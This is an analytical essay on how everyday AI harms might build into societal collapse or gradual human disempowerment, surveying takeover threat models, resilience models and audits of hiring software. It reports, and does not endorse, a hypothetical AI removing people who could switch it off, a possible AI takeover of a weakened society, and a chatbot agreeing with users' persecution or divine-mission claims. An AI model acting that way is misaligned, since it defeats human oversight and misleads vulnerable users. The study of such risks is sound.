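The three domains are supposed to weaken one another. A company that saves money by replacing its staff can spend some of it on lobbying and advertising, which makes further replacement easier. If the government responded by taxing the profits and paying everyone an income, citizens would come to depend on the state for their living just as it stopped depending on them for revenue. Similarly, a government that protected people from manipulative machine-made content would gain power over what they read. In *Prioritization of Risks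 from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one participant linked this to surveillance, imagining the largest AI companies selling the data they hold to governments that want to watch their citizens.

Oil states are the best available test of the argument about revenue, and the evidence is mixed. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it remains one. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals didn't generally make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied that oil has hindered democracy since about 1980, after governments took over revenue that had gone to foreign companies. If both are right, the danger is greater for countries that don't have strong democratic institutions when they start receiving the revenue.

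### What narrower systems could do

The full argument depends on machines that can do most human work. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence mainly because machines become competitive alternatives to them "in almost all societal functions". They also expect machine labour to become too fast and complex for people to oversee. Everyday systems fall well short of these capabilities, as they do of those in Christiano's argument.

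Partial automation can increase workers' power. If software ran nine tenths of a port and 50 technicians did the rest, a strike by those technicians would close it. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a similar effect in a simplified model of a whole economy, where wages rise at first and collapse only as automation nears completion. People whose entire job disappeared early would still lose their bargaining power, but the population as a whole would keep much of it until late in the process.

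The argument about the state holds up better. A ruler who wants to ignore the public doesn't have to replace most workers, only the people whose refusal could bring him down. If oil already funds the state, those people are mainly in the army and the police. The Chinese evidence suggests that facial recognition lets a police force manage with fewer officers. If software had let the Stasi manage with a tenth of its staff and informers, it would still have needed about 26,000 people. They would have been much easier to pay well and check for loyalty, but they could still have refused.

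### Krook on handing over decisions

People might also lose control by giving it away. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that is far better than people at almost everything and sincerely acts in humanity's interests. His argument has four assumptions.

1. People have free will, and nothing could adequately compensate them for losing their autonomy.
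2. AI will become smarter than people at a wide range of tasks.
3. People will hand over more and more decisions, until it seems irrational to make their own and get worse results.
4. Institutions will then come to favour the machine's decisions and resist human ones.

The outcome resembles a conservatorship, in which a court gives a guardian control over the life of someone it considers unable to manage their own affairs. Krook thinks AGI might take similar control of the whole human race, for humanity's own good, and that people's skills would then decay. He compares people in that position to the "happy slave" whom American slave owners described to defend slavery.

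The comparison to slavery is too strong for most delegation, because people can usually end it, as a driver can turn off a navigation app. The fourth assumption is what makes the arrangement permanent. Spears regained control because she could ask a court outside the arrangement to end it, but humans under AGI would have no such court unless they had kept one.

Krook assumes a machine well beyond everyday systems, but some of his examples involve technology that already exists. He cites a study of insurance claims in which Waymo's self-driving cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers and 92% fewer injury claims. If figures like these hold up, insurers might charge so much to cover human drivers that few people could afford to drive. A system that can only drive could therefore take away people's choice to drive. But those people could still vote, argue and change the traffic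 laws, so the examples don't amount to a general loss of autonomy unless automation takes away political choices too.

### Legal control and the chance to refuse

One objection is that the law gives machines no power. They can't vote, and people own the companies that run them. Shareholders can dismiss the managers, and voters can tax the profits or ban the product. People can also keep political influence after their labour stops mattering. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies are well known for avoiding policies that anger them. The disabled people in Arkansas who lost hours of care had little economic leverage but still won their court case against the state.

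The reply is that legal rights depend on other people to enforce them. Pensioners can rely on workers who have parents and expect to grow old, and the judges in Arkansas were human too. Kulveit and colleagues also expect that politicians who keep formal authority will rely on AI to advise them what the law is and what it should be. This doubt is reasonable for a fully automated society but much weaker for one in which people still run the courts and the police, which is the only kind that everyday machine learning can produce. Even if owners do keep control, a small group of them might need nobody else, which would disempower most people, though not humanity as a whole.

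Another objection is that people can take back what they delegate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. Delegation routinely meets neither condition, because people keep the power to change the rules. In 2006, Dutch campaigners showed how easily someone could tamper with the computers on which most of the country voted, and by 2008 the government had gone back to paper and pencil. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios more generally for leaving out this kind of organised resistance.

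Going back was easy for the Dutch, since no rival state gains anything when they count votes slowly. A company would find it much harder to give up software that its competitors use, as would an army at war. Skills can also fade. Doctors at four Polish clinics started using AI to spot growths during some colonoscopies. When they worked without it, the share of examinations in which they found a growth that could become cancerous fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so something else may have changed at the same time. The doctors could presumably relearn the skill, as long as somebody can still teach it.

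### Attempts to measure disempowerment

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study so far, concerns individuals. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Another language model rated each relevant conversation for the risk that the user would come to believe something false, let the chatbot make moral judgements for them, or hand over personal decisions. Severe cases of the most common risk, false beliefs, made up 0.076% of conversations. In many of these, the chatbot had agreed with a user's claims of persecution or of a divine mission.

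The risk was concentrated in conversations about personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. Evidence of actual harm was rarer. In 0.048% of all conversations, users appeared to have adopted and acted on false beliefs, and in 0.018% they had done something out of keeping with their own values, such as sending a message the chatbot had written and regretting it. These figures are probably underestimates, because users who regret following the advice may never return to report it.

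In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know why, and the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users also rated the moderate or severe cases more favourably than average, so a company that trained its chatbot on user approval alone could make the problem worse.

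The percentages may be unreliable. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a rater that always answered "mild" would be within one level on every case except the severe ones. The base-rate problem applies here too. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two thirds of the 0.076%. Several of the researchers work for Anthropic, although the results don't reflect well on its product.

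None of this measures the loss of influence that gradual disempowerment describes. Someone could get excellent advice from a chatbot while losing all say over the government, or the reverse. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a formal index of one person's disempowerment. It takes what she could have achieved without an adviser and subtracts what she can expect after taking its advice, judged by her original goals. If she would have scored 60 alone and scores 75 with help, her disempowerment is −15, which is a gain. Yet she might now manage only 40 if the adviser disappeared. The paper therefore also tracks what she could still secure by her own choices, which would fall in Krook's benevolent future. The paper doesn't cover advisers that change her goals, and its theory has not been tested against data.

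There are proposals for whole societies too. *Memetic Capture* (2026) sets out an index of human influence over culture, one part of which is

production index = 1 − (α₁*A*₁ + α₂*A*₂ + …),

where *A*₁ is the share of people's attention in one area of culture that goes to AI-generated work, and α₁ is the weight given to that area. If machines had 40% of the attention in music and 10% in news, and both counted equally, the index would be 0.75. Giving music 90% of the weight would lower it to 0.63, although nobody's habits had changed.

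Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes. Official statistics include neither figure, but they do include labour's share of income. The US government's measure of that share for private business has fallen by several percentage points since 2000. Most of that fall came before language models were widely used, and economists also attribute it to trade, weaker unions and the growth of a few very profitable companies.

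## How separate harms could combine into collapse

A country can suffer several of the harms in the earlier sections at once, such as a faulty benefits system, a mistrustful public and fragile markets, and its neighbours may well have the same problems. Only a mistaken nuclear launch looks able to cause a worldwide collapse by itself. Some writers argue that the harms could cause one together, because each makes the others worse or makes recovery harder.

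### A map of indirect routes

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, drew such connections as a graph, with arrows leading from present and near-future AI systems to dangers that researchers already recognised, such as nuclear war and pandemics. Most paths pass through AI's effects on power relations (between states, states and companies, or states and their citizens) or on the information people receive.

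| Kind of link | Where it starts | What it could make worse |
|---|---|---|
| AI arms race | Tension between states | The danger from a future human-level AI, and neglect of other dangers |
| Great-power war | Tension between states | Nuclear and biological risk |
| Deliberate misuse | AI systems themselves | Engineered diseases, and disinformation on social media |
| Changes in collective behaviour | Social media | Political decisions, pandemics and climate change |
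| Lobbying and regulation | Relations between states and companies | Political decisions |
| Surveillance | Relations between states and citizens | The chance of a stable repressive regime |
| Carbon emissions | Training of AI models | Climate change |

Along one path, two states that fear falling behind in AI start to cooperate less. If their rivalry led to war, either side might use nuclear weapons. Even without a war, the rivalry would take money and attention away from dealing with other dangers. On this graph, cyberattacks matter only because they could increase the tension. Along another path, false claims on social media persuade people to refuse a vaccine, so a pandemic lasts longer and kills more of them.

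These arrows are hypotheses. The paper cites a good deal of evidence for the first step of many paths but much less for the later steps. It doesn't estimate the strength of any step, and the arrows all look the same even though their strengths must differ enormously. For carbon, it cites an estimate that training one language model released 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide, less than a hundred-millionth of what the world emits in a year, although data centres have grown a great deal since then.

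Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tentatively suggest that an effect with many arrows matters more than one with few. Tension between states would then matter most, because it affects five of their six sources of risk, and surveillance would matter less, because it leads only to a repressive regime. They call such deductions "speculative at best". Counting arrows seems a poor guide, because a single strong arrow to a permanent worldwide dictatorship could outweigh several weak ones to climate change.

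Later evidence has weakened at least one link in the graph. The paper treats it as well documented that ranking systems cause extreme polarisation, but the Facebook and Instagram experiments published the following year found no measurable change in polarisation over three months. The graph may also be missing a link. The paper describes no arrow directly from AI to nuclear risk, so the graph would not cover a warning system that registered sunlight as missiles.

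Ord's figure for great-power war, up to 1.7 percentage points of existential risk this century, allows a very rough estimate for one path. If everyday machine learning made such a war 5% more likely (an invented figure), it would add about 0.08 points, or 1 in 1,200. This small addition is about eight times Ord's estimate for all natural risks together. If better warning systems and intelligence made war 5% less likely instead, everyday machine learning would reduce the risk by the same amount. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen acknowledge that AI could help people deal with existential risks, but they deliberately say little about its benefits. Their graph does not show whether the overall effect is to raise or lower the risk.

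### One decisive event or many small ones

A graph of this kind shows what might affect what, but not how a society would get from ordinary problems to collapse. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, proposes a sequence of events. She contrasts two hypotheses:

- On the decisive hypothesis, the existential risk from a superintelligence (a machine far more capable than people) is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential.
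- On the accumulative hypothesis, existential risk from AI results from a build-up of smaller and less severe disruptions, which gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

The usual example of a decisive catastrophe is Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligence told to make paperclips. It takes over factories and power stations to make more paperclips, and it removes the people who might switch it off. The accumulative hypothesis describes a catastrophe that involves no such AI.

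Kasirzadeh describes both using systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a complicated whole affect one another. She divides the process into four stages. The first is a perturbation, or initial disturbance. In the decisive case this is the superintelligence, and in the accumulative case it is many AI systems that each do some local harm. The second is propagation, in which the disturbance spreads to whatever depends on the part that failed. A superintelligence could reach almost everything, whereas ordinary systems affect particular clusters of institutions. The food supply could be one such cluster. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, warns that where farming relies on AI for irrigation, pest control and deliveries, a failure in one could spread quickly to the others.

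In the amplification stage, the damage grows as it spreads. One system's wrong output may become another's input, or the effects may feed back to their source. In one of Kasirzadeh's examples, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government increases it further. Finally, society reaches a threshold beyond which a modest shock causes sudden and drastic change. Kasirzadeh compares this to glass shattering under increasing pressure, but she doesn't try to say where the threshold lies.

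Other work has adopted the distinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the field, divides systemic risks into decisive and accumulative ones, and lists mass unemployment and the erosion of knowledge as accumulative. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that harm from repeated daily use is hard to notice because it can develop without any single event that clearly breaks a rule. The paper describes its own scenario as an illustration, not as evidence that systems follow such a course, and the review's categories aren't evidence of this either.

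Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis is less plausible than the decisive one. That comparison won't much alarm someone who considers a takeover by a superintelligence very unlikely, so the case for the accumulative hypothesis has to rest on its stages.

### The scenario for 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates them with a thought experiment set in 2040, when AI assistants and internet-connected devices are part of almost everything people do. She calls it "the perfect storm MISTER", for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. The last column of the table gives a rough judgement of what each part requires.

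| Part of the scenario | The world in 2040 | Does it need more than everyday systems? |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Fake recordings and personalised propaganda make rational public debate nearly impossible | Partly, because assistants adapt their persuasion to each person |
| Insecurity | Networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, and laboratories with little expertise design deadlier diseases | Yes |
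| Surveillance and erosion of trust | Democracies watch their citizens much as dictatorships do, and people censor themselves | No |
| Economic destabilisation | Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth | Mostly, because machines also do the work that was meant to replace those jobs |
| Rights infringement | Discriminatory profiling and breaches of privacy are routine | No |

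In one scenario, collapse starts with an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents. Billions of people lose electricity, and already unstable markets crash. Riots follow. Years of fake news have left people too suspicious of one another to cooperate, and faults in other AI systems disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy at home to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

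The attack on three continents is the step that most clearly goes beyond everyday machine learning. Somebody has to plan it, and in the scenario the attackers have AI that can act by itself. Software that scores transactions for fraud or ranks news can't attack a power grid, though systems with some of the abilities in the scenario may arrive before 2040.

The accumulative hypothesis doesn't depend on this trigger. A solar storm could damage grids on several continents without AI being involved. In March 1989, a much smaller storm cut off electricity to about six million people in Quebec for roughly nine hours. If distrust and fragile markets turned a severe solar storm into a collapse, everyday machine learning systems would have been a risk factor, not the direct cause.

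The last step has the least support. Spain and Portugal had their electricity back within a day of the 2025 blackout, partly because their neighbours could help. Restoring power on three continents would be far harder, especially if the attack destroyed large transformers, which can take years to replace. Such a long blackout might well kill a great many people. But Kasirzadeh doesn't explain why the survivors and their descendants would never rebuild, so the scenario is a civilisational catastrophe but not necessarily an existential one.

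### Failures that cause further failures

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the strength of the connections. (It is only an illustration, with invented figures, as is the model of resilience that follows it.) Suppose each failure causes *m* further failures on average, each of those causes *m* more, and so on. As long as *m* is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

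1 + *m* + *m*² + *m*³ + … = 1/(1 − *m*).

If each failure directly causes an average of *m* others, one initial failure leads to an average of 2 failures in total, counting the first, when *m* is 0.5. The total is 10 when *m* is 0.9 and 100 when *m* is 0.99. Raising *m* by 0.09 makes little difference in a loosely connected society, but it can multiply the damage by ten in one where *m* is already close to 1.

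Two manageable problems can also combine into a much larger one. Suppose an electrical failure causes 0.5 further electrical failures on average, and a telephone failure causes 0.5 further telephone failures. If the networks don't affect each other, each initial failure leads to an average of 2 failures, counting itself. If each failure also causes 0.4 failures in the other network, it causes 0.9 in all, and the average total rises to 10. Engineers who examined only their own network would miss most of the danger. But if each failure caused only 0.1 failures in the other network, the total would be just 2.5. Whether two harms combine into a much larger one therefore depends on how strongly they affect each other.

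If *m* is above 1, a cascade can keep growing until nothing is left for it to break. Even so, most cascades may stop early by chance. When *m* is 1.1 and the number of further failures varies at random (following a Poisson distribution), about 82% of cascades die out. A handful of crashes and blackouts that ended quickly therefore can't establish that *m* is below 1, though thousands would be good evidence.

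The formula leaves out failures with a common cause. The faulty CrowdStrike update, for instance, crashed each computer directly, and the crashes didn't spread from one to the next. The formula also assumes that connections only do harm. In 2010 Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues modelled a power grid and a communications network that depended on each other, and found that such a pair could collapse much more abruptly than a single network. In 2017 Mert Korkali and colleagues published a more realistic simulation, which included how electricity flows and how operators use communications to control a failing grid. In all but the most extreme version, closer links between the two networks made the grid less vulnerable.

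*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) warns that a mistake in a decentralised electricity grid run by AI could bring a whole society to a halt. The example is hypothetical, and the paper describes research on such risks as only beginning. A test of the warning would also have to account for how the connections within the grid help engineers contain a fault.

### When damage outpaces repair

A cascade can be over in a day. The accumulative hypothesis also needs harm to build up over years, so it depends on how quickly societies repair themselves. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines societal resilience as the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms. Let *R* stand for resilience, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Each year society repairs a share *r* of whatever it has lost, and new harm removes an amount *d*:

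*R* next year = *R* + *r*(1 − *R*) − *d*.

Resilience stops changing when the year's repairs equal the year's harm, which happens when *R* is 1 − *d*/*r*. The table shows where resilience settles and how much would remain after a sudden shock of 0.4.

| Share repaired each year (*r*) | New harm each year (*d*) | *R* settles at | *R* after the shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
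| 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.25 | Nothing left |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.17 | Nothing left |

In the first row, the harm never stops, but society settles at 0.75 and survives the shock, so constant harm doesn't have to accumulate. Society becomes fragile only if the harm grows, as in the second row, or if repair weakens, as in the last two. Even a very long list of AI harms can't show that either is happening.

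No single number could describe a country's resilience. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) points out that resilience is always resilience to some particular threat, and a state with excellent hospitals may be helpless in a banking crisis. The model also assumes that society repairs the same share of the damage no matter how weak it has become. Kasirzadeh, by contrast, thinks accumulated harm reduces society's ability to correct itself.

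A small change to the model captures her idea. Let the share repaired each year be 0.2*R*, so that a weaker society repairs less:

*R* next year = *R* + 0.2*R*(1 − *R*) − *d*.

This society can repair at most 0.05 a year, when *R* is 0.5. If new harm is 0.045 a year, resilience falls from 1 to about 0.66 and stays there. If new harm is 0.055 a year, repairs can never keep up, and resilience falls to zero in about 80 years. For more than half of that time, *R* is between 0.7 and 0.3 and falling so slowly that people could easily mistake it for stability.

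A shock can now do permanent damage too. With harm at 0.045 a year, resilience can return to 0.66 only if it stays above about 0.34. A shock of 0.4 would cut it from 0.66 to 0.26, and it would then keep falling even if the yearly harm stayed the same.

This is close to what the accumulative hypothesis describes, and it doesn't require superintelligence. But the result depends entirely on the assumption that repair weakens as resilience falls. If people repair more when things get worse, as they often do after a flood or a scandal, the threshold may disappear.

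### Why repair might weaken

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, gives some reasons to expect weaker repair. A polycrisis is a set of crises that together do more harm than the sum of what each would do alone. In his threat model, AI causes several distinct harms, their interaction makes things much worse, and the result causes or amounts to an existential catastrophe. He claims only that this is plausible enough to deserve study, not that it is likely.

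For the second part, he describes four ways some harms could leave society less able to deal with others. Unemployment and inequality could produce a large group of frustrated people who want to overthrow the elite, and the resulting conflict would weaken the state. Repeated disasters could exhaust institutions, as COVID-19 did when it left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Rich people could protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, and so have less reason to use their power to solve the problem. Disinformation could prevent people from agreeing on what the problem is.

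All four could happen to some extent with today's technology, but the harms would have to be very large to cause collapse. Bales mentions WannaCry, malicious software that hit Britain's National Health Service in 2017, as an example of what a cyberattack can cost. It cost the service £92 million, less than a thousandth of its annual budget. The service could afford an attack like that every year, although the attack also led to cancelled operations.

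Bales also assumes that AI will eventually match or surpass people at many tasks. His three paths to existential catastrophe are an extreme concentration of power, a gradual transfer of most important decisions to AI, and a takeover by AI systems that a weakened society can't resist. None of them fits everyday machine learning well. A better fit appears only in a footnote, where he notes that a society less able to respond would be more vulnerable to pandemics or nuclear war.

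He accepts that harms can also reduce one another. For example, a dramatic accident might lead to strict regulation that prevents other kinds of harm. He sets this possibility aside to examine the worst cases, much as NASA's engineers list the ways a mission could fail. That makes sense for deciding what to investigate, but engineers also estimate how likely each failure is, and that requires accounting for the safeguards.

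### Two objections that Kasirzadeh answers

Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or preventing recovery. Kasirzadeh replies that none of them was as interconnected as the modern world, and cites COVID-19 as a local crisis that quickly became global.

Interconnection could make a collapse worldwide, but that isn't enough to make it permanent. World output fell by about 3% in 2020, during the pandemic, but more than recovered the following year. International connections spread the virus, but they also helped scientists in several countries share data and develop vaccines in less than a year.

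A stronger form of her reply would be that a worldwide collapse leaves nobody outside it to help. After the palace states of Greece fell around 1200 BC, people there stopped writing. They started again some four centuries later, with an alphabet adapted from the Phoenicians. Survivors of a global collapse would have no such neighbours to learn from. But they would have millions of books, and people in Mesopotamia, China and Central America each invented writing without an alphabet to copy. Recovery might be slow and miserable, but history gives little reason to think it would be impossible.

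The other objection is that nobody can track or predict how so many small disruptions will combine, so the accumulative hypothesis is of little practical use. Kasirzadeh regards the hypothesis's complexity as an advantage, arguing that the real world is complicated too and that a theory that reflects this can help people decide what to monitor. She proposes a network of bodies that watch different sectors and share their data, as financial regulators do, and recommends computer simulations to test and refine the hypothesis.

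Even if the accumulation hypothesis is realistic, it may be impossible to test if its proponents can respond to every crisis society survives by saying that the threshold hasn't been reached yet. The second resilience model suggests a testable prediction, that a society should recover more slowly from small shocks as it approaches the threshold. In that model, half the effect of a small shock disappears in about five years when yearly harm is 0.03, but in nearly eleven years when it is 0.045. Ecologists have looked for this slowing in lakes and fisheries, and researchers could look for it in society by measuring how long hospitals, courts or markets take to return to normal after a disruption. If recovery times stayed the same or fell as AI spread, that would count against the hypothesis.

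Simulations would need the same care. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), the best-known attempt to simulate the whole world, used system dynamics, the method Kasirzadeh recommends. In its standard run, population and industry collapsed during the twenty-first century as resources ran out. The following year, researchers at the University of Sussex added improvements of a percent or two a year in finding resources, recycling and controlling pollution, and the collapse no longer happened. A simulation of accumulating AI harms could easily be as sensitive to assumptions about repair.

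### Resistance, and the conflict it could cause

Jedlička thinks the accumulative scenarios go wrong at this point. He argues that Kasirzadeh's account and the theory of gradual disempowerment both include only positive feedback, which reinforces a change, and leave out negative feedback, which would slow or reverse the harm. He thinks they omit it because they treat people as onlookers and technology as the force that drives history.

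He gives examples of workers who resisted. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, the Writers Guild of America fought for rules on AI in its 2023 strike. The workers whose jobs AI now threatens are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the Luddites.

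He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stricter rules on AI and a tradition of protecting workers, China's government can control both the technology and what people say about it, and the United States leaves much more to companies. A harm that spreads unchecked in one might spread less easily in another. Such differences would lower *m* in the cascade formula, and a country that escaped the worst could help the others recover.

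Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and mentions that negative feedback could at some point stop containing the damage, so the charge that she ignores negative feedback altogether isn't quite fair. Her scenario also includes resistance and conflict, but the resistance never works. Protests against surveillance lead to more surveillance, and riots after the blackout make the chaos worse. The United States and China form rival blocs, which divide the world economy without protecting anyone. Jedlička is right that writing a scenario in which every reaction makes things worse means assuming much of the conclusion.

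He himself thinks conflict over AI could become the major disruption. He imagines a bloc of people whose income depends on AI facing a movement of people who have lost their jobs or their independence to it. He calls the possible break a "social singularity", the point at which society's reaction to the expected arrival of very advanced AI becomes powerful enough to change the technology's course. This could happen before such AI exists, or even if it never does.

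In a bank run, even a sound bank can fail because enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Jedlička notes that, similarly, whether the public blames AI for a round of redundancies may matter more than whether AI caused them. On this view, modest software could help to start a serious conflict if people believed it was about to replace them.

The Luddites didn't threaten civilisation or even the British state, which sent about 12,000 soldiers against them and largely suppressed the movement within two years. Jedlička uses such cases to suggest what might happen, but doesn't estimate how likely a larger conflict is. A violent struggle over AI between nuclear-armed states would be far more dangerous than the Luddite riots, but fear of machines would be only one of many reasons states have for fighting.

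He also warns about survivorship bias. Societies have often escaped technological traps by correcting themselves, but people who study only the escapes may become too confident about escaping the next trap. He worries most about a machine with superior intelligence, which could disrupt correction in ways that no earlier technology has. A fraud score or a recommender system can't outwit the people who try to fix it, so the record of past corrections, including the failures, is a much better guide for everyday machine learning.

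## Whether institutions correct harmful systems

Both sides of the argument depend on how well societies correct harmful systems. The accumulative hypothesis fails if repair keeps pace with new harm, as it can in the resilience model above. But those who call the harms local and correctable need to show that someone is correcting them.

Correcting harmful systems slowly is much less dangerous than correcting too few of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that organisations introduce 100 seriously faulty systems a year and each lasts three years before someone corrects it. The number in use will level off at about 300. But if courts and regulators can handle only 60 cases a year, the backlog will grow by 40 every year.

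### From a harm to a repair

Correcting a harmful system usually takes five steps. Someone has to detect the harm, complain about it, prove what caused it, obtain an order or agreement to change the system, and then repair both the system and the damage.

Detecting a harmful system can depend on luck. In 2020, the online tutoring company iTutorGroup rejected a woman's application, then offered her an interview when she reapplied with a later date of birth, according to a lawsuit that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission later brought. The commission alleged that the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. *Digital Decisions, Tangible Consequences* (Rana, 2026) reports that the company settled in 2023 for $365,000. The case involved more than 200 qualified applicants, so the settlement came to less than $1,825 each.

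The applicant could expose this rule because it was simple. If a learned model had taken a few points off older people's scores, the company might have rejected both of her applications or accepted both, and she would not have found out that her age counted against her.

Secrecy also makes harm hard to prove. As Rana points out, a rejected applicant has no record of which facts the system used, which version scored her or why she fell below the threshold, because the organisation holds those records. O'Sullivan complains in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* (2026) that the burden of proof therefore rests on the party with the least information.

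Cost stops many people who do suspect something from suing. Someone who has lost $500 won't pay a lawyer $5,000 to get it back. Ten thousand such people have lost $5 million between them, which would easily pay for a lawsuit, but they first have to find one another. The Australian and Arkansas cases succeeded partly because class-action lawyers and a legal-aid office could combine many small claims.

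Harmful systems are also harder to correct when an employer buys screening software from a supplier, because the employer may be unable to inspect the model and the supplier can say that its customers make the decisions. In *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in 2023, a job applicant sued the software supplier instead of the employers who had rejected him. In 2024, a federal judge allowed the case to go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. According to O'Sullivan, the litigation was still under way in January 2026, so deciding who is responsible can take years.

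The last step, compensating the people harmed, can be the slowest. An agency can switch off a model in an afternoon, but Dutch parents were still waiting for compensation years after the country's highest administrative court had reversed its position.

### People who check the machine's advice

Many rules try to avoid this long process by requiring a person to review the score before anyone acts on it. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He concluded that people can't reliably do the checking the policies expect, and that the policies create a false sense of security because an agency can defend a poor system by pointing to the official who approves its decisions. Green would instead make agencies show, before they adopt a system, that it suits the decision and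 that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

Later experiments mostly support his pessimism. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for either a job or a loan. Some worked alone, some had advice from a model that used gender and nationality, and others had advice from a "fair" model that didn't. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned that relying on the one that used gender and nationality might lead them to discriminate.

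Gaudeul and colleagues report elsewhere that participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory model as the fair one, and did so in 55% of cases. A person who ignored the advice and chose at random would match it about half the time, so participants were not following it blindly. The fair model reduced bias against women but not bias about nationality, because participants could still override it in favour of their compatriots.

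Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found a stronger effect in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They gave 528 people four minutes per round to pick three of five job applicants, with or without advice from a simulated AI system. Without advice, people chose White and non-White applicants at equal rates. When the advice favoured one group, they favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time.

The researchers had made the CVs about equally good, so following the advice never meant hiring a worse candidate, and a sensible person might well have used it to break a tie. This is still a serious problem for oversight, because a reviewer who sees one shortlist at a time can find every choice reasonable and miss a pattern that would be obvious across a thousand shortlists.

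The best evidence for human oversight comes from *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomised trial (sample size 4,681) at a child-protection agency in the United States. Teams of about five social workers decided which reported families to investigate. For some families, the teams saw a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. They could ignore the score.

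Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose cases came with a score, although the teams didn't investigate more families overall. The teams didn't simply pick the families with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that the score freed them to discuss what it left out, such as a recent change in the household. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better with the score than the algorithm would have done alone. They couldn't test this directly because a trial in which the algorithm decided by itself was neither legal nor practical.

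These results are compatible. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately gave their models only facts that the participants could also see, so the participants had little to add except their own preferences. The social workers had the details of the latest allegation, time to talk, and colleagues who might disagree. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, also describes some judges who outperform algorithmic recommendations, apparently by using additional information well. In one trial it covers, judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time.

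Human oversight therefore seems most useful when the person knows something relevant that the machine doesn't, and has time to use it. An agency that buys software to save on staff is unlikely to provide five people to discuss each case. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most of the controlled studies use artificial checking tasks. For that reason, the social workers' trial should count for more than its small share of the literature suggests.

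### New York's audits of hiring software

An audit can find patterns that no individual reviewer would see. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated hiring tools to get a yearly independent bias audit and publish the results. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75.

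The law doesn't require employers to act on a low ratio. Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that only 19 audits linked to the law appeared in its first six months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. Some of the other employers may not have used such software, so an outsider couldn't tell whether an employer without a report had broken the law.

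Even a published audit may reveal little. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules do not specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, or whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. A tool could look fair when audited alone even if recruiters followed its advice selectively.

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible breach. The comptroller's staff found 17 that the agency had missed, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers. If all of these were real breaches, the agency detected about 6% of them.

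Public bodies have similar trouble tracking their own software. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes a later audit that found New York City relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. The comptroller had already found that New York State lacked an effective framework for governing AI in its own agencies.

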